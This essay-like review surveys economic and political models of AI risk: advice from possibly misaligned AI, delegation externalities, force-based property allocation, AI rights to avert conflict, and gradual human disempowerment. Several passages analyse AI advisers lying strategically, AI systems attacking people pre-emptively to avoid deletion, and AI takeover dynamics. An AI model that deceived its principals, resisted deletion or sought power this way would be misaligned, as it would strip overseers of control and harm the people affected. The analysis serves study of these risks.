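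Suppose the attribute splits the patients 40–60, and the 40% group are exactly those who need treatment. An aligned system reports this, and the hospital gains 0.4 per patient. A misaligned system reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two-thirds of the larger group do. This also adds up to 40% of all patients, so the hospital notices nothing, treats all of the larger group, and loses 0.6 per patient.

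The hospital can protect itself by using an attribute that singles out a smaller group. If just under 20% of patients are in one group, a misaligned system can no longer get the rest treated, because it would have to claim that at least half of them needed treatment, which would be more than 40% of all patients. The best choice depends on how likely the system is to be misaligned.

| Patients singled out | Gain per patient if aligned | Gain per patient if misaligned | Best when the chance of misalignment is |
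|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.4 | −0.6 | Below one-third |
| Just under 20% | About 0.2 | About −0.2 | Between one-third and one-half |
| None | 0 | 0 | Above one-half |

In this example, the hospital is justified in using a system with a 40% chance of being hostile because a wrong treatment does no more harm than a right one does good. If the harm were 999 times the benefit, the hospital should use the system only if the chance of misalignment were below 0.1%.

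In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) study someone who receives advice and has information of her own. With a known probability, the adviser is aligned and reports honestly. Otherwise it may report anything, and she prepares for the worst. They prove that her best policy is to take reports within a certain range, the "trust region", at face value and to treat any report outside it as if it were at the nearest edge. For instance, a doctor whose trust region runs from 20% to 80% would take a report of 60% at face value but treat a report of 99% as 80%.

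If there are only two possibilities, such as whether a tumour is malignant, advice is useless unless the adviser is more likely than not to be aligned. Otherwise, a misaligned adviser can mix truth and lies so that the advice carries no information. With more possibilities, the threshold can be much lower. Suppose a doctor faces ten equally likely diagnoses, and her adviser has a 20% chance of being aligned. Even if a misaligned adviser would always name a wrong diagnosis, the advice she receives is right 20% of the time, twice as often as a guess. But if she has only two possible actions and no information of her own, she again needs an adviser with at least a 50% chance of being aligned.

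The doctor and the hospital keep control of the decision and, unlike the driver in Oberman's model, do not come to rely on the AI more over time. They also know the probability that the AI is aligned, which nobody has measured for a real system. Under these assumptions, we can safely use an AI system that we do not fully trust if it has little influence over the outcome and the worst outcome is bearable, contrary to the claim that we can never do so.

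### From one principal to a civilisation

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) proves that delegating every kind of decision to an AI system makes sense only if its values are almost the same as the principal's. Delegating one kind of decision can make sense with much looser alignment, if the system is more accurate or can do more than the principal. A hospital might therefore delegate diagnosis, a bank its lending and a ministry its forecasts. If enough organisations did this, AI would make most of a society's important decisions. That would be close to delegating everything, although nobody had chosen to and the systems were not aligned well enough for it.

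Each organisation also weighs only its own gains and losses. Suppose 1,000 firms can each gain 10 by delegating to an AI system, and each system has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster that costs every firm 1,000. Delegating adds only 1 to a firm's own expected losses, so the firm goes ahead, even though this adds 1,000 to the expected losses of all the firms together. If all of them delegate and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. Carlier and Davidson mention this gap between the principal's loss and everyone's, and suspect that principals in economic models would take such risks when competition is strong enough, for example in wartime.

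If an AI system makes mistakes in a shop's accounts, the owner bears the cost and replaces the system, and 1,000 such shops lose about 1,000 times as much. Hanson's proportional scaling works well here because the mistakes are independent and the owner can find a replacement. It works less well if most shops use copies of the same system, the likely replacements are copies too, and the courts also use copies to handle claims. Owners rely on rival agents and honest courts to keep q low, and a single fault could then compromise them all.

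Rents could also shift wealth to AI agents over time, even if every principal gains by paying them. In the launch example, the manager's rent of 5 is about 16% of the average output of 32, and the owner is still better off for having paid it. If AI agents did all such work and kept their rents, they would receive about 16% of this income without making any principal worse off. If they also reinvested a larger share of their income than people did, they could eventually own most of the wealth, as in the reinvestment example. This could happen only if they were able to keep what they earned. Carlier and Davidson note that people will own AI systems at first, and that operators switch some systems off after each use, which would make it hard for those systems to save.

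A principal has a single set of goals, but humanity has one only under a given rule for combining what people want. Treating humanity as a single principal would therefore require some institution to choose that rule and write the contract on humanity's behalf. That institution would itself be an agent, much as rulers are agents of their citizens, and someone would have to keep it from seizing what it was supposed to look after.

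## Economies in which force decides who owns what

In the example of the manager who considered seizing the patents, courts usually protect property. Economists who want to study a takeover need models in which nobody guarantees ownership, and a few such models exist.

### The jungle

In *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, Piccione and Rubinstein (2007) replaced each agent's initial holdings in the standard market model with a rank by strength. Everyone knows the ranking, and a stronger agent can take anything from a weaker one without using up any resources. An equilibrium is an allocation in which no agent wants anything it could take from a weaker agent or from the goods that nobody holds.

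Suppose three people live near three houses, and each can occupy only one.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora (strongest) | River | Hill | Forest |
| Eli | River | Forest | Hill |
| Finn (weakest) | Forest | River | Hill |

Dora takes the river house. Eli wants it too but cannot take it from her, so he takes the forest house. That leaves Finn with the hill house, his last choice. The outcome is Pareto efficient, because Finn could do better only if Dora or Eli moved somewhere they liked less. If the order of strength were reversed, Finn would get the forest house, Eli the river house and Dora the hill house, and that outcome would also be efficient.

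Letting agents choose in order of strength always produces an equilibrium. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that this equilibrium is unique and efficient if agents prefer mixtures to extremes and their preferences and capacity to consume vary smoothly. Their model also limits how much each agent can consume. If there are 12 loaves for three people and nobody can eat more than 5, the strongest gets 5, the next 5 and the weakest 2, whereas without the limit the strongest would get all 12.

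Rubinstein presents the model in lectures as an introduction to economics at the "University of the Jungle". Students at real universities learn that voluntary exchange is efficient and tend to take this as a recommendation of markets. He wants them to notice that a lecturer could recommend the jungle on the same grounds.

Suppose an AI system arrives that is stronger than all three people and can use 5 loaves. It takes 5, the strongest person keeps 5, the next is left with 2, and the weakest gets nothing. The two weaker people have each lost food to someone more powerful, yet the new allocation is as efficient as the old one. In this model, power determines who owns what, which the standard market model cannot show. But the ranking is exogenous, so the economist has to add the AI system's arrival by assumption, and people have no way to regain their places.

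### How much an advantage is worth

In the jungle, someone who is slightly stronger can take everything. Economists who study conflict usually assume something less extreme. They use a contest success function, which turns the resources each side commits to a conflict into its chance of winning or its share of the prize. If the two sides commit C_1 and C_2, a common version gives the first side

p_1 = C_1^m / (C_1^m + C_2^m).

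The number m measures how decisive the conflict is. If one side commits four times as much as the other, its share is 67% when m is 0.5, 80% when m is 1 and about 98% when m is 3. As m rises further, the outcome approaches that of the jungle. An economist would have to guess m for a conflict between people and AI systems, because none has happened.

In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) observed that poorer or smaller combatants often improve their position relative to richer ones. His explanation is that it is in their interest to put a larger share of their resources into fighting. He thought this helped explain why governments redistribute income from rich to poor.

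Heley (2022) sets out the model's equations in *The Paradox of Power*. Each side divides its resources between producing and fighting. Their output goes into a common pool, and the fighting determines each side's share. Suppose one side has 400 units of resources and the other has 100, and each unit put into production adds one unit to the pool. Solving for the equilibrium gives the following results.

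| Decisiveness m | Richer side puts into fighting | Poorer side puts into fighting | Richer side's income | Poorer side's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 124 | 100 | 153 | 124 |
| 3 | 155 | 100 | 193 | 52 |
| 4 | 153 | 100 | 209 | 38 |

The poorer side puts everything into fighting, because its own production would add little to the pool and fighting gives it a claim on what the other side produces. When m is 1, it ends up with 124, more than the 100 it could have produced in peace, and the ratio of the richer side's wealth to the poorer side's falls from 4:1 to about 1.2:1. When m is 3, the ratio is still slightly below 4:1, but when m is 4, it rises to 5.5:1. This matches Hirshleifer's conclusion that the richer side improves its relative position only when conflict is decisive enough. Fighting also uses up about half of the 500 that the two sides could have produced together.

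AI systems would probably start as the poorer side, since people own nearly everything, so the paradox suggests that they could improve their relative position early on. The same effect might later protect people if they became the poorer side. But the example assumes that both sides fight equally well. If each side has 100 units, m is 1, and the AI side gets nine times as much out of each unit it puts into fighting, then the AI side commits 25 units to fighting and people commit 75, yet the AI side takes three-quarters of the pool.

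In 1992, Stergios Skaperdas also studied the choice between producing and coercing in a world without property rights. Peace is possible in such a world if a little force achieves little. Suppose two sides with 100 each produce as much as they can and split the 200 equally. If one side diverts 10 to fighting, only 190 is left to share, so it gains only if it gets more than 52.6%. If 10 units of force would get it just 51%, both sides go on producing. An unequal peace is easier to break. A side that had been getting 30% would gain from diverting 10 to fighting if its share rose above 31.6%, a rise of only 1.6 percentage points. Under the formula above, a peace in which neither side arms is impossible, because even the smallest force wins everything against an unarmed opponent.

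### The paperclip maximiser

The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a highly intelligent AI that turns the whole Earth into paperclips because its only goal is to make as many as possible. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2017) put this AI in the jungle. It begins with no strength but can use resources to gain some, and each gain lets it take the property of people who were slightly stronger than it. If every step up uses fewer resources than it brings in, the AI climbs to the top and takes everything. Limits on consumption do not protect anyone, because the AI can always use more material.

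Gans then adds two assumptions. The AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with narrower goals, and it can gain power only by switching on one that specialises in power. That specialist would be stronger than the paperclip AI and would seize everything it could, including the paperclip AI's resources, to become stronger still. The paperclip AI would then make no paperclips. It therefore faces the same control problem as the people who built it, and Gans concludes that it would not switch on the specialist. It would still switch on AIs that research better ways of making paperclips, because they could not take anything from it. It would have to get its materials by trade, so people would be no worse off.

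The argument depends on the new AI having different goals. Gans accepts that an AI that could improve itself while keeping its original goal would take everything, and he says his paper cannot settle whether an AI could do this. An AI might also gain power by running more copies of itself, which would have no obvious reason to have different goals. Or it might not need a new AI. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used abilities they already had.

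His AI also treats betrayal as certain. Suppose it can make 10 tonnes of paperclips if it holds back. If it creates a power-seeking AI, it gets 1,000 tonnes if the new AI stays obedient and none otherwise. If it cares only about the average amount, it should create the new AI whenever the chance of obedience is above 1%.

People are already taking a similar gamble. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have agreed that AI poses risks on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war, yet their companies are still racing to build AGI. Understanding the control problem has not stopped them, so it might not stop an AI either.

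In *AI and the paperclip problem*, Gans (2018) shows that an AI that wants more resources will not necessarily seek power, because gaining power can be risky for it too. He concluded that the greater danger was a person deliberately building an AI to acquire power, and nothing in his model would make that AI hold back.

### Trading with AI systems instead of fighting them

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, think the law could make conflict less likely. At present an AI system is its owner's property, and the owner may delete or retrain it. A system with goals of its own would expect this and so have a reason to strike first, and people would expect that in turn. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with these payoffs, where "attack" means trying to disempower the other side permanently.

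| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the two villages' choice to fish hard. Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because it already expects to be shut down.

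A right not to be deleted might help, but only if the payoffs are suitable. Suppose people make an AI work for them and leave it 1,500, keeping 3,500 for themselves. The AI gets more by obeying than the 1,000 it would get by starting a war, and people get more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people could not leave the AI the 1,000 it needs and still keep the 3,000 they need. The AI might also doubt that people would honour a right that costs them money.

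Salib and Goldstein therefore propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. A treaty never to attack would be worthless, because there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small deals, such as an AI designing a vaccine in exchange for computing power. If each deal gives each side a payoff of 3, each side earns 5,001 after 1,667 deals, which is more than it could get by attacking. Mutual attack remains an equilibrium even then, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting AIs these rights would also signal that people intend to cooperate.

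The calculation gives future deals the same weight as present ones. If each side instead discounts the future by more than 0.06% per deal, no number of deals is worth as much as attacking. At 0.1%, for example, an endless series of deals is worth only 3,000. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would, in general, only increase the number of deals needed, but that is true only below the 0.06% limit. If the sides make a deal every day, the limit is about 20% a year, which is not very hard to stay under. If they make one a year, both sides have to be extraordinarily patient.

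The model also gives an attacker a total of 5,000 no matter when it attacks, even if it has earned more than that from trade. A real attacker would presumably keep its earlier earnings and could attack once trade had made it strong enough. The payoffs are only illustrative. The gains from trade might grow over time, but so might the gains from attacking.

Salib and Goldstein discuss two other difficulties. The first is that people must have something to sell. An AI limited by its supply of computer chips may pay people to maintain its servers even if it could do the job better, because people do not need chips to live. But if an AI is limited by energy, its best strategy may be to seize the power supply, because keeping people alive uses up the energy it needs. The second difficulty is that AIs could use their earnings to become powerful enough to win a war with few losses. Salib and Goldstein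 reply that conflict with AIs of roughly human ability is nearly certain without rights, so rights at worst delay it. That conclusion follows from the payoffs they chose. If people could contain such AIs by other means, giving the AIs property might create a new danger. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to copy or improve themselves, and would make the other rights conditional on AIs not using their wealth to become more dangerous.

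Guive Assadi also favours property rights for AIs, but his case does not depend on their wanting to employ people. He names this as the difference between his proposal and Salib and Goldstein's in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). In *The case for AI property rights*, he asks why the other 49 US states do not change the constitution and take Alaska's wealth, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion, even though they could easily win a civil war. His main answer is that if they did, nobody would trust property rights anywhere, and the economy would collapse. AIs that owned property might spare people's property for the same reason.

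This protection is weaker if the owners can agree to rob one recognisable group and nobody else. According to a history that Salib and Goldstein quote, the Portuguese Inquisition did something like this when it took the assets of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with Portugal, as Assadi's argument would predict, but this did not prevent the seizures.

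### Peace on the stronger side's terms

People could lose control even if peace lasts. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side therefore expects 40% from a war and would prefer any peaceful division that gives it more. If the AI side's chance of winning were 90%, it would expect 72% and people would expect 8%. People would then do better to accept 10% than to fight, and the AI side could get the other 90% without attacking anyone or breaking a contract.

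The shift from even odds to 90% could itself lead to war. Suppose people have a 90% chance of winning now but expect it to fall to 10%. A war today would give them 72% on average. The AI side could promise to leave them that much for ever, but once it was stronger it could demand a new division. People therefore have a reason to attack while they are still stronger. Political scientists call this a Thucydides trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power.

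Salib and Goldstein argue that trade avoids the trap because it makes both sides richer, and it could. If trade multiplied total resources by ten, 8% of the new total would be worth 80% of the old one, more than people could expect from a war today. But people's share of influence would still have fallen to 8%, so Christiano's worry about that share would remain.

In these examples, people are on one side and AI systems on the other. Salib and Goldstein justify treating AIs as one player by arguing that copies with the same goals could act together. People are less united, and a company or government might side with AI systems against its human rivals. Piccione and Rubinstein's basic model does not allow alliances. If it did, and Dora's strength were 5, Eli's 4 and Finn's 3, Eli and Finn could together take the river house from Dora. They could also protect the homes they already had by promising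 to help each other.

Police forces and courts depend on promises of this kind, made among far more people. The three models of conflict either leave out such institutions or take them as given, so they cannot show how people might build or lose them. If AI systems did police work, Finn's house might be safe only while those systems, or whoever commanded them, wanted to protect it.

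## Why rulers respond to people they depend on

Rulers have so far needed people to serve in the police, fund it and, most of the time, obey it. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with Simon Johnson, built a theory of democracy on this dependence. They distinguish power granted by law, such as the right to vote, from de facto power, which comes from what a group can do, such as strike, revolt or withhold taxes. In work published between 2000 and 2006, they argued that ruling elites gave the vote to people who had de facto power and might have used it.

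### Why elites gave people the vote

Suppose a country produces 100 a year, of which a rich elite keeps 60 and the poor majority receives 40. If the poor revolt, the fighting permanently destroys a share μ of output and they take everything that is left. They gain from revolting if

100(1 − μ) > 40,

so revolt pays only if it destroys less than 60% of output. If it would destroy 30%, the poor would get 70 and the elite nothing. The elite would do better to give up 30 and keep 30.

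The poor have no reason to trust this offer. They can organise a revolt only at unusual times, such as during a war or a slump, say one year in ten. In that year the elite can promise them 70 a year for ever, but once the danger has passed it will prefer to pay 40 again. The promise is time-inconsistent, like the government's promise not to build levees. Even if the elite handed over everything in each dangerous year, the poor would average only 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 40 = 46 a year. If they are patient, they will revolt and take 70 a year instead.

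Giving the poor the vote solves this problem, because a poor majority can then set taxes even in years when there is little threat of revolt. Earl Grey, the prime minister who widened the British franchise in 1832, told Parliament that he wanted to prevent the need for revolution.

A constant threat of revolt can therefore make it unnecessary to give the poor the vote. If the poor could revolt in at least half of all years, temporary concessions could average 70 and prevent a revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson used this to explain why Germany, which had a very strong socialist movement, got a welfare state decades before full democracy.

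Some evidence supports the theory. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen (2014) found that European governments between 1820 and 1938 were more likely to extend the vote after revolutionary events in other countries. But governments also had motives other than fear of revolt. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico (2004) argued that much of Britain's elite wanted a larger electorate because it would make politicians spend on public goods such as sewers instead of on favours. The theory also does little to explain why women got the vote, since few governments feared that women would overthrow them. *Democracy, Democratization, Institutions, and Inequality* (2025), a commentary on the work of Acemoglu and his co-authors, lists expectations and social mobilisation alongside credible threats as influences on the bargain.

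Now suppose automated surveillance and armed drones raise the share of output a revolt would destroy from 30% to 70%. Revolting would leave the poor with 30, less than the 40 they already have. The threat of revolt disappears, so the elite no longer has a reason to concede anything. It could cut the poor's income to 30 before a revolt became worthwhile. If a revolt would destroy 95% of output, it could cut their income to 5.

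People who already have the vote are safer, but their position also rests on de facto power. Suppose voters have left the elite with 30, and a coup would restore the old division, which gave the elite 60. Coups are unattractive because soldiers may refuse to take part and workers may strike, so that a coup fails or destroys more than half of output. If machines did the soldiers' and workers' jobs, a coup might destroy only 20% of output, which would leave the elite with 0.8 × 60 = 48. Voters could still prevent it by cutting the elite's taxes until it kept 48. They would keep the vote but lose 18 of the 30 it had won them.

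### The contest between state and society

In *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2022) replaced the occasional threat of revolt with a continuous contest. The elite builds up the state's capacity to tax, judge and police, while the rest of society builds up its capacity to organise. Both capacities help the country produce more, but each side also uses its own against the other. A contest success function converts the two capacities into each side's chance of winning, and the winner sets policy. Adding capacity costs less once a side has passed a certain threshold. A tax office, for example, has to train and station its inspectors before it can collect much, but can then expand cheaply.

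Where a country ends up depends on how strong its elite and its society are relative to each other at the start. If the elite is much stronger, society gives up competing and the state becomes despotic, as in early modern Prussia. If society is much stronger, the elite gives up and the state stays weak, as in Montenegro, which had only a powerless theocracy until the twentieth century. If the two are closely matched, each keeps building its strength to avoid falling behind, and both become strong. Acemoglu and Robinson call the result an inclusive state and give Switzerland as their example. An inclusive state ends up with more capacity than a despotic one, because an elite without a serious rival has less reason to keep investing.

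Three countries are too few to test the model properly, though they can illustrate it. In the model, whether a technology that strengthens the state is good for citizens depends on where the country starts. The same boost can turn a weak state into an inclusive one, or an inclusive state into a despotic one. AI that helped officials collect taxes and solve crimes might therefore increase people's control over their future in a country where the state can barely function, and reduce it in a country where state and society are evenly matched. A country moving towards despotism can still recover in the model, but the longer it has been moving that way, the harder it becomes to reach an inclusive state.

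Papazyan (2025), in *The Economics of Power Consolidation*, extends this kind of contest from two sides to any number. Power is an asset that contenders pay to build up and that decays if they neglect it. If a contender has a probability p of winning, a little extra power improves its chances at the rate

λp(1 − p),

where λ measures how strongly power affects who wins. This is largest when p is one-half, which is why two evenly matched rivals keep building while a contender that is far ahead or far behind has little to gain.

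Among N equally strong contenders, each wins with probability 1/N. If λ is 4 and the prize is worth 1, the gain from extra power falls as follows.

| Equal contenders | Each one's chance of winning | Gain per unit of extra power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.64 |
| 12 | 8.3% | 0.31 |
| 13 | 7.7% | 0.28 |

Equality lasts only if this gain is greater than the cost of maintaining the last unit of power. If that cost is 0.3, at most twelve contenders can stay equal. Papazyan proves that in a large enough society only dictatorships and small oligarchies are stable. A person with no power has almost no chance of winning, and acquiring a little makes hardly any difference. But a dictator facing millions of such people has reason to stay strong, because their tiny chances of winning add up.

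The result assumes that contenders are not very patient. If they are patient enough, equality becomes the only stable outcome. Equality can also survive in large societies if the resources at stake grow fast enough with the population. Contenders in the model cannot form alliances, but a contender may itself be a group, so the number of groups a country is divided into matters more than the number of people. People may be able to resist an elite if they can act together, but not if they are split into a thousand factions.

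Papazyan suggests that the model explains why power and wealth are becoming more concentrated in so many countries and that the trend will not correct itself. But he does not test the model against data. The number of competing groups in a country probably changes too slowly to explain why inequality in many rich countries fell for much of the twentieth century and then rose.

### What else people are needed for

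People influence their societies every day without threatening revolt. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the economy, culture and the state serve human interests tolerably well for two reasons. The first is that people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, boycotting companies or choosing what to teach children. The second is that these systems cannot run without people's work and thought, so they have to keep people alive, reasonably healthy and willing to take part. The paper suggests that the second reason may matter more, and that we overlook it because we have never seen a society that could run without people.

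Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and about 60% of output goes to workers. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI gains an advantage over its competitors, but may lose it if it insists on checking every decision the AI makes. Expectations speed up this replacement, because when people think AI will soon do a job, students have little reason to train for it and companies have little reason to train them. As wages shrink relative to output, a smaller share of production is aimed at what people want to buy.

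Culture has depended on people because ideas needed human minds to survive. Many harmful ideologies have spread anyway, but communities badly damaged by their beliefs tended to lose out to others, which put a rough limit on how harmful beliefs could become. AI systems that write, recommend and summarise could keep an idea in circulation however much it harmed the people who held it. An early and mostly harmless example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and users could then easily prompt other companies' models to imitate it.

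States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued in 1990 that this need pushed states to become more responsive to their citizens. A government that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Human officials can also refuse orders or apply harsh rules leniently. If AI systems generated most tax revenue, staffed the security forces, and wrote and interpreted the law, a government would lose these reasons to keep its citizens content, and citizens could no longer resist in these ways.

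Kulveit and his co-authors argue that a loss of human influence in one system makes losses in the others more likely. If people lost their wages, for instance, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but this would only move the problem from the economy to politics. Today a government depends on money that its citizens earn. Under such a scheme, citizens would depend on money from the government just when it needed them less. Companies that profited from AI could meanwhile spend some of their profits on lobbying and advertising, which would weaken the laws and attitudes that held them back.

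Kulveit and his co-authors distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or become much richer, but decide less and less. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them. Making each AI system follow instructions would not be enough to prevent either. Kulveit and his co-authors say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

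The paper makes this argument in words, without equations for estimating how fast people would lose influence. It also relies on the strong historical claim that societies have served people mainly because they needed them. This claim is hard to test because compassion, religion and law developed in the same societies that needed workers and soldiers.

### Wages without leverage

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo models the part of the argument that concerns work. He assumes that computers can eventually do every kind of useful work, given enough computing power ("compute"), and that compute grows without limit. He separates bottleneck work, without which growth would stall, from supplementary work, which people value but growth does not require. Energy production might be bottleneck work, and live theatre might be supplementary. He proves that computers eventually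 do some of every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do it too, and that some supplementary work may remain entirely human.

In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, output approaches

Y = A(Q + C),

where Q is the amount of compute, C is the amount it would take to replace everyone's work, and A is what a unit of compute produces. A worker earns what it would cost to replace her with compute. If that takes 10 units, each of which produces £3,000 a year, her wage is £30,000. For an economy with 1,000 such workers, the figures are as follows.

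| Units of compute | Total output | Total wages | Workers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | £60 million | £30 million | 50% |
| 90,000 | £300 million | £30 million | 10% |
| 990,000 | £3 billion | £30 million | 1% |

Wages stay the same while workers' share of output approaches zero. Supplementary work does not change this, because an employer would replace any worker who charged more than the cost of the compute that could do her job.

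Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. If they did, some workers could leave, set up an economy without AGI and produce what they used to. The proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If the workers also needed land or energy, they would have to compete for it with the AGI economy, and they might lose. Restrepo, who is optimistic about wages, and Kulveit, who fears absolute disempowerment, disagree about this danger. Restrepo thinks it is limited because AGI would help to expand the supply of energy and usable land. Even in his model, the wages of particular groups of workers can fall suddenly when computers become able to do the last task that only those workers could do.

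His figures also give a rough idea of timing. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and, in his calculation of labour's share, the human brain's at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸. To match all eight billion human brains together, compute would have to grow 8,000-fold to 8 million-fold. If AGI already existed and compute doubled every year, labour's share would fall to about half in 13 to 23 years. But a computer may not need to match a whole brain to do someone's job, in which case the share would fall sooner.

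Because compute and human work add together in Restrepo's equation, a general strike would reduce output by exactly the strikers' wages, and the owners of compute would still earn AQ. Before AGI, a general strike also idles the owners' machines, so they have a reason to settle. In Restrepo's economy, people can earn more than they do today and still have no bargaining power. He similarly observes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, whereas in the AGI world "we would not be missed".

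### What happened in oil states

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine named the political version of this problem the "intelligence curse" in a series of essays in 2025. They argued that governments and companies that earn their money from AI would have little reason to invest in ordinary people, just as some oil-funded governments neglect their citizens. Political scientists call countries funded this way rentier states. Their governments can keep taxes low, which gives citizens less reason to demand a say, and can buy the loyalty of the army and other powerful groups. If the argument about dependence is right, oil should make countries less democratic.

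Michael Ross tested this in 2001 with data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He compared each country's oil exports, as a share of its national income, with its score for democracy five years later. Countries where oil exports made up a larger share of income were less democratic, even after he allowed for differences in income and religion. The pattern also appeared outside the Middle East.

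Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that such comparisons mix up cause and effect. A badly governed country may depend on oil because it has developed few other industries. They therefore used records from between 1800 and 2006 to test whether each country became less democratic as it came to rely more on oil and minerals. They also compared these countries with neighbours that had few resources. They found no long-run harm to democracy and, if anything, a benefit.

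Jørgen Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data in 2014 and found that oil did hinder moves to democracy, but only from about 1980. They attributed the change to oil-producing governments nationalising the industry in the 1970s, because foreign companies had taken much of the profit until then. Kevin Tsui (2011) had tried to separate cause from effect by studying oil discoveries, which depend partly on geology and luck. He estimated that finding 100 billion barrels, roughly what Iraq started with, left a country's democracy score almost 20 percentage points below its trend after thirty years.

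Another study from 2014, by David Wiens, Paul Poast and William Roberts Clark, examined dictatorships and democracies separately, using data on 166 countries between 1816 and 2006. Greater dependence on resources made dictatorships less likely to become democracies, but had no appreciable effect on whether democracies survived. This fits Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the intelligence curse. Money that does not depend on the population's work seems to help dictators stay in power, particularly when the government controls it, but it does not seem to bring down established democracies. If the same holds for AI, the political effect of its profits would depend partly on who receives them and whether the country is already a democracy when they arrive.

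But even the richest oil state needs people to guard its ruler and run its ministries, so AI could reduce a government's dependence on its people more than oil has. A government might, however, depend more on AI companies than on oil companies. It can seize an oilfield and keep pumping, but an AI company's staff, and perhaps its models, might move abroad. A government that relied on taxing AI companies might therefore have to please them, which would not necessarily help its citizens.

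### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He notes that these scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. Historically, people have also organised against technologies they disliked, which can slow or reverse a trend. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

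He lists several ways people could change the course of events. They might mobilise against AI, provoking others to mobilise for it. Countries might adopt it at different speeds and diverge. Some people might grow attached to AI systems, while others rejected them because they felt pushed. People would also respond to their beliefs about AI, even false ones, much as customers who wrongly think a bank is failing can cause it to fail. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI. This break could come before the AI does.

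The theory of the franchise partly supports this criticism. If the poor can get 70 by revolting today but expect to get only 30 once security is automated, they are in a Thucydides trap, with a reason to fight before their position weakens. The elite has a reason to speed up the automation. People who saw the change coming would therefore be more likely to fight over it than to drift into it. They could also demand lasting protections now, while they can still threaten to revolt.

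For this to happen, people must see the danger in time and be able to act together. Gradual replacement makes both harder, because each step, such as a tax office buying better software, may be small and popular. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist, and answer that companies and governments would use their growing resources to oppose them. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect more conflicts and reversals than they describe. But he does not estimate how strong the opposing feedback would be, so his criticism does not rule out that people could resist for years, win some conflicts and still lose influence overall.

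### Votes, shares and constitutions

Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies are wary of cutting pensions because pensioners vote. If everyone were in the same position, they might still be able to vote for high taxes on AI and a comfortable income. This is a serious objection to the idea that political influence always comes from work. But pensioners live among working-age people who are often their children, who expect to grow old themselves, and who staff the army and the courts. If nobody were needed, there would be no such group to protect the others.

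Ownership is another possible source of influence. Restrepo suggests either redistributing the income from compute or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the returns. If people owned the compute in his model, they would still have an income even though labour's share was close to zero. Owners could also vote on what companies did. But like a family that owns a company it no longer understands, they might formally have the final say while leaving the decisions to AI.

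Since 1982, Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled that residents had no automatic right to the full amount. Voters responded in 2018 by electing a governor who had promised larger dividends. Politicians controlled how much residents received from their shared stake in the fund, and residents would have had little recourse if they had been unable to vote those politicians out.

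A constitution could protect both the vote and the dividend by making them hard to abolish. Papazyan doubts that formal limits are enough, and cites earlier work by Acemoglu and Robinson showing that elites can use de facto power to get round them. But the political scientist Barry Weingast argued in 1997 that a constitution can create de facto power. Citizens who disagree about most things can rarely coordinate against a government, but if a constitution sets clear limits, everyone knows when the government has broken them and can expect others to resist too. In Papazyan's model, a constitution might make many small contenders act as a single larger one.

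Constitutional limits work only if resistance can still hurt the government. They would therefore offer more protection if they kept the government partly dependent on people, for example by requiring humans to command troops, make arrests and decide court cases. Officials could then still refuse an unlawful order. But a country that kept people in these jobs might fall behind a rival that replaced them with machines. Its citizens might then want to drop the rule for their own safety, even if no elite forced them to.

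## Races and selection that no participant intends

A country may replace its soldiers with machines because a rival might do so first, even if it does not want the world that results. In some economic models, this kind of competition takes control away from people even though everyone chooses sensibly. Some describe a race to build AGI that may end in catastrophe. Another describes how other machines slowly crowd out the ones that serve people.

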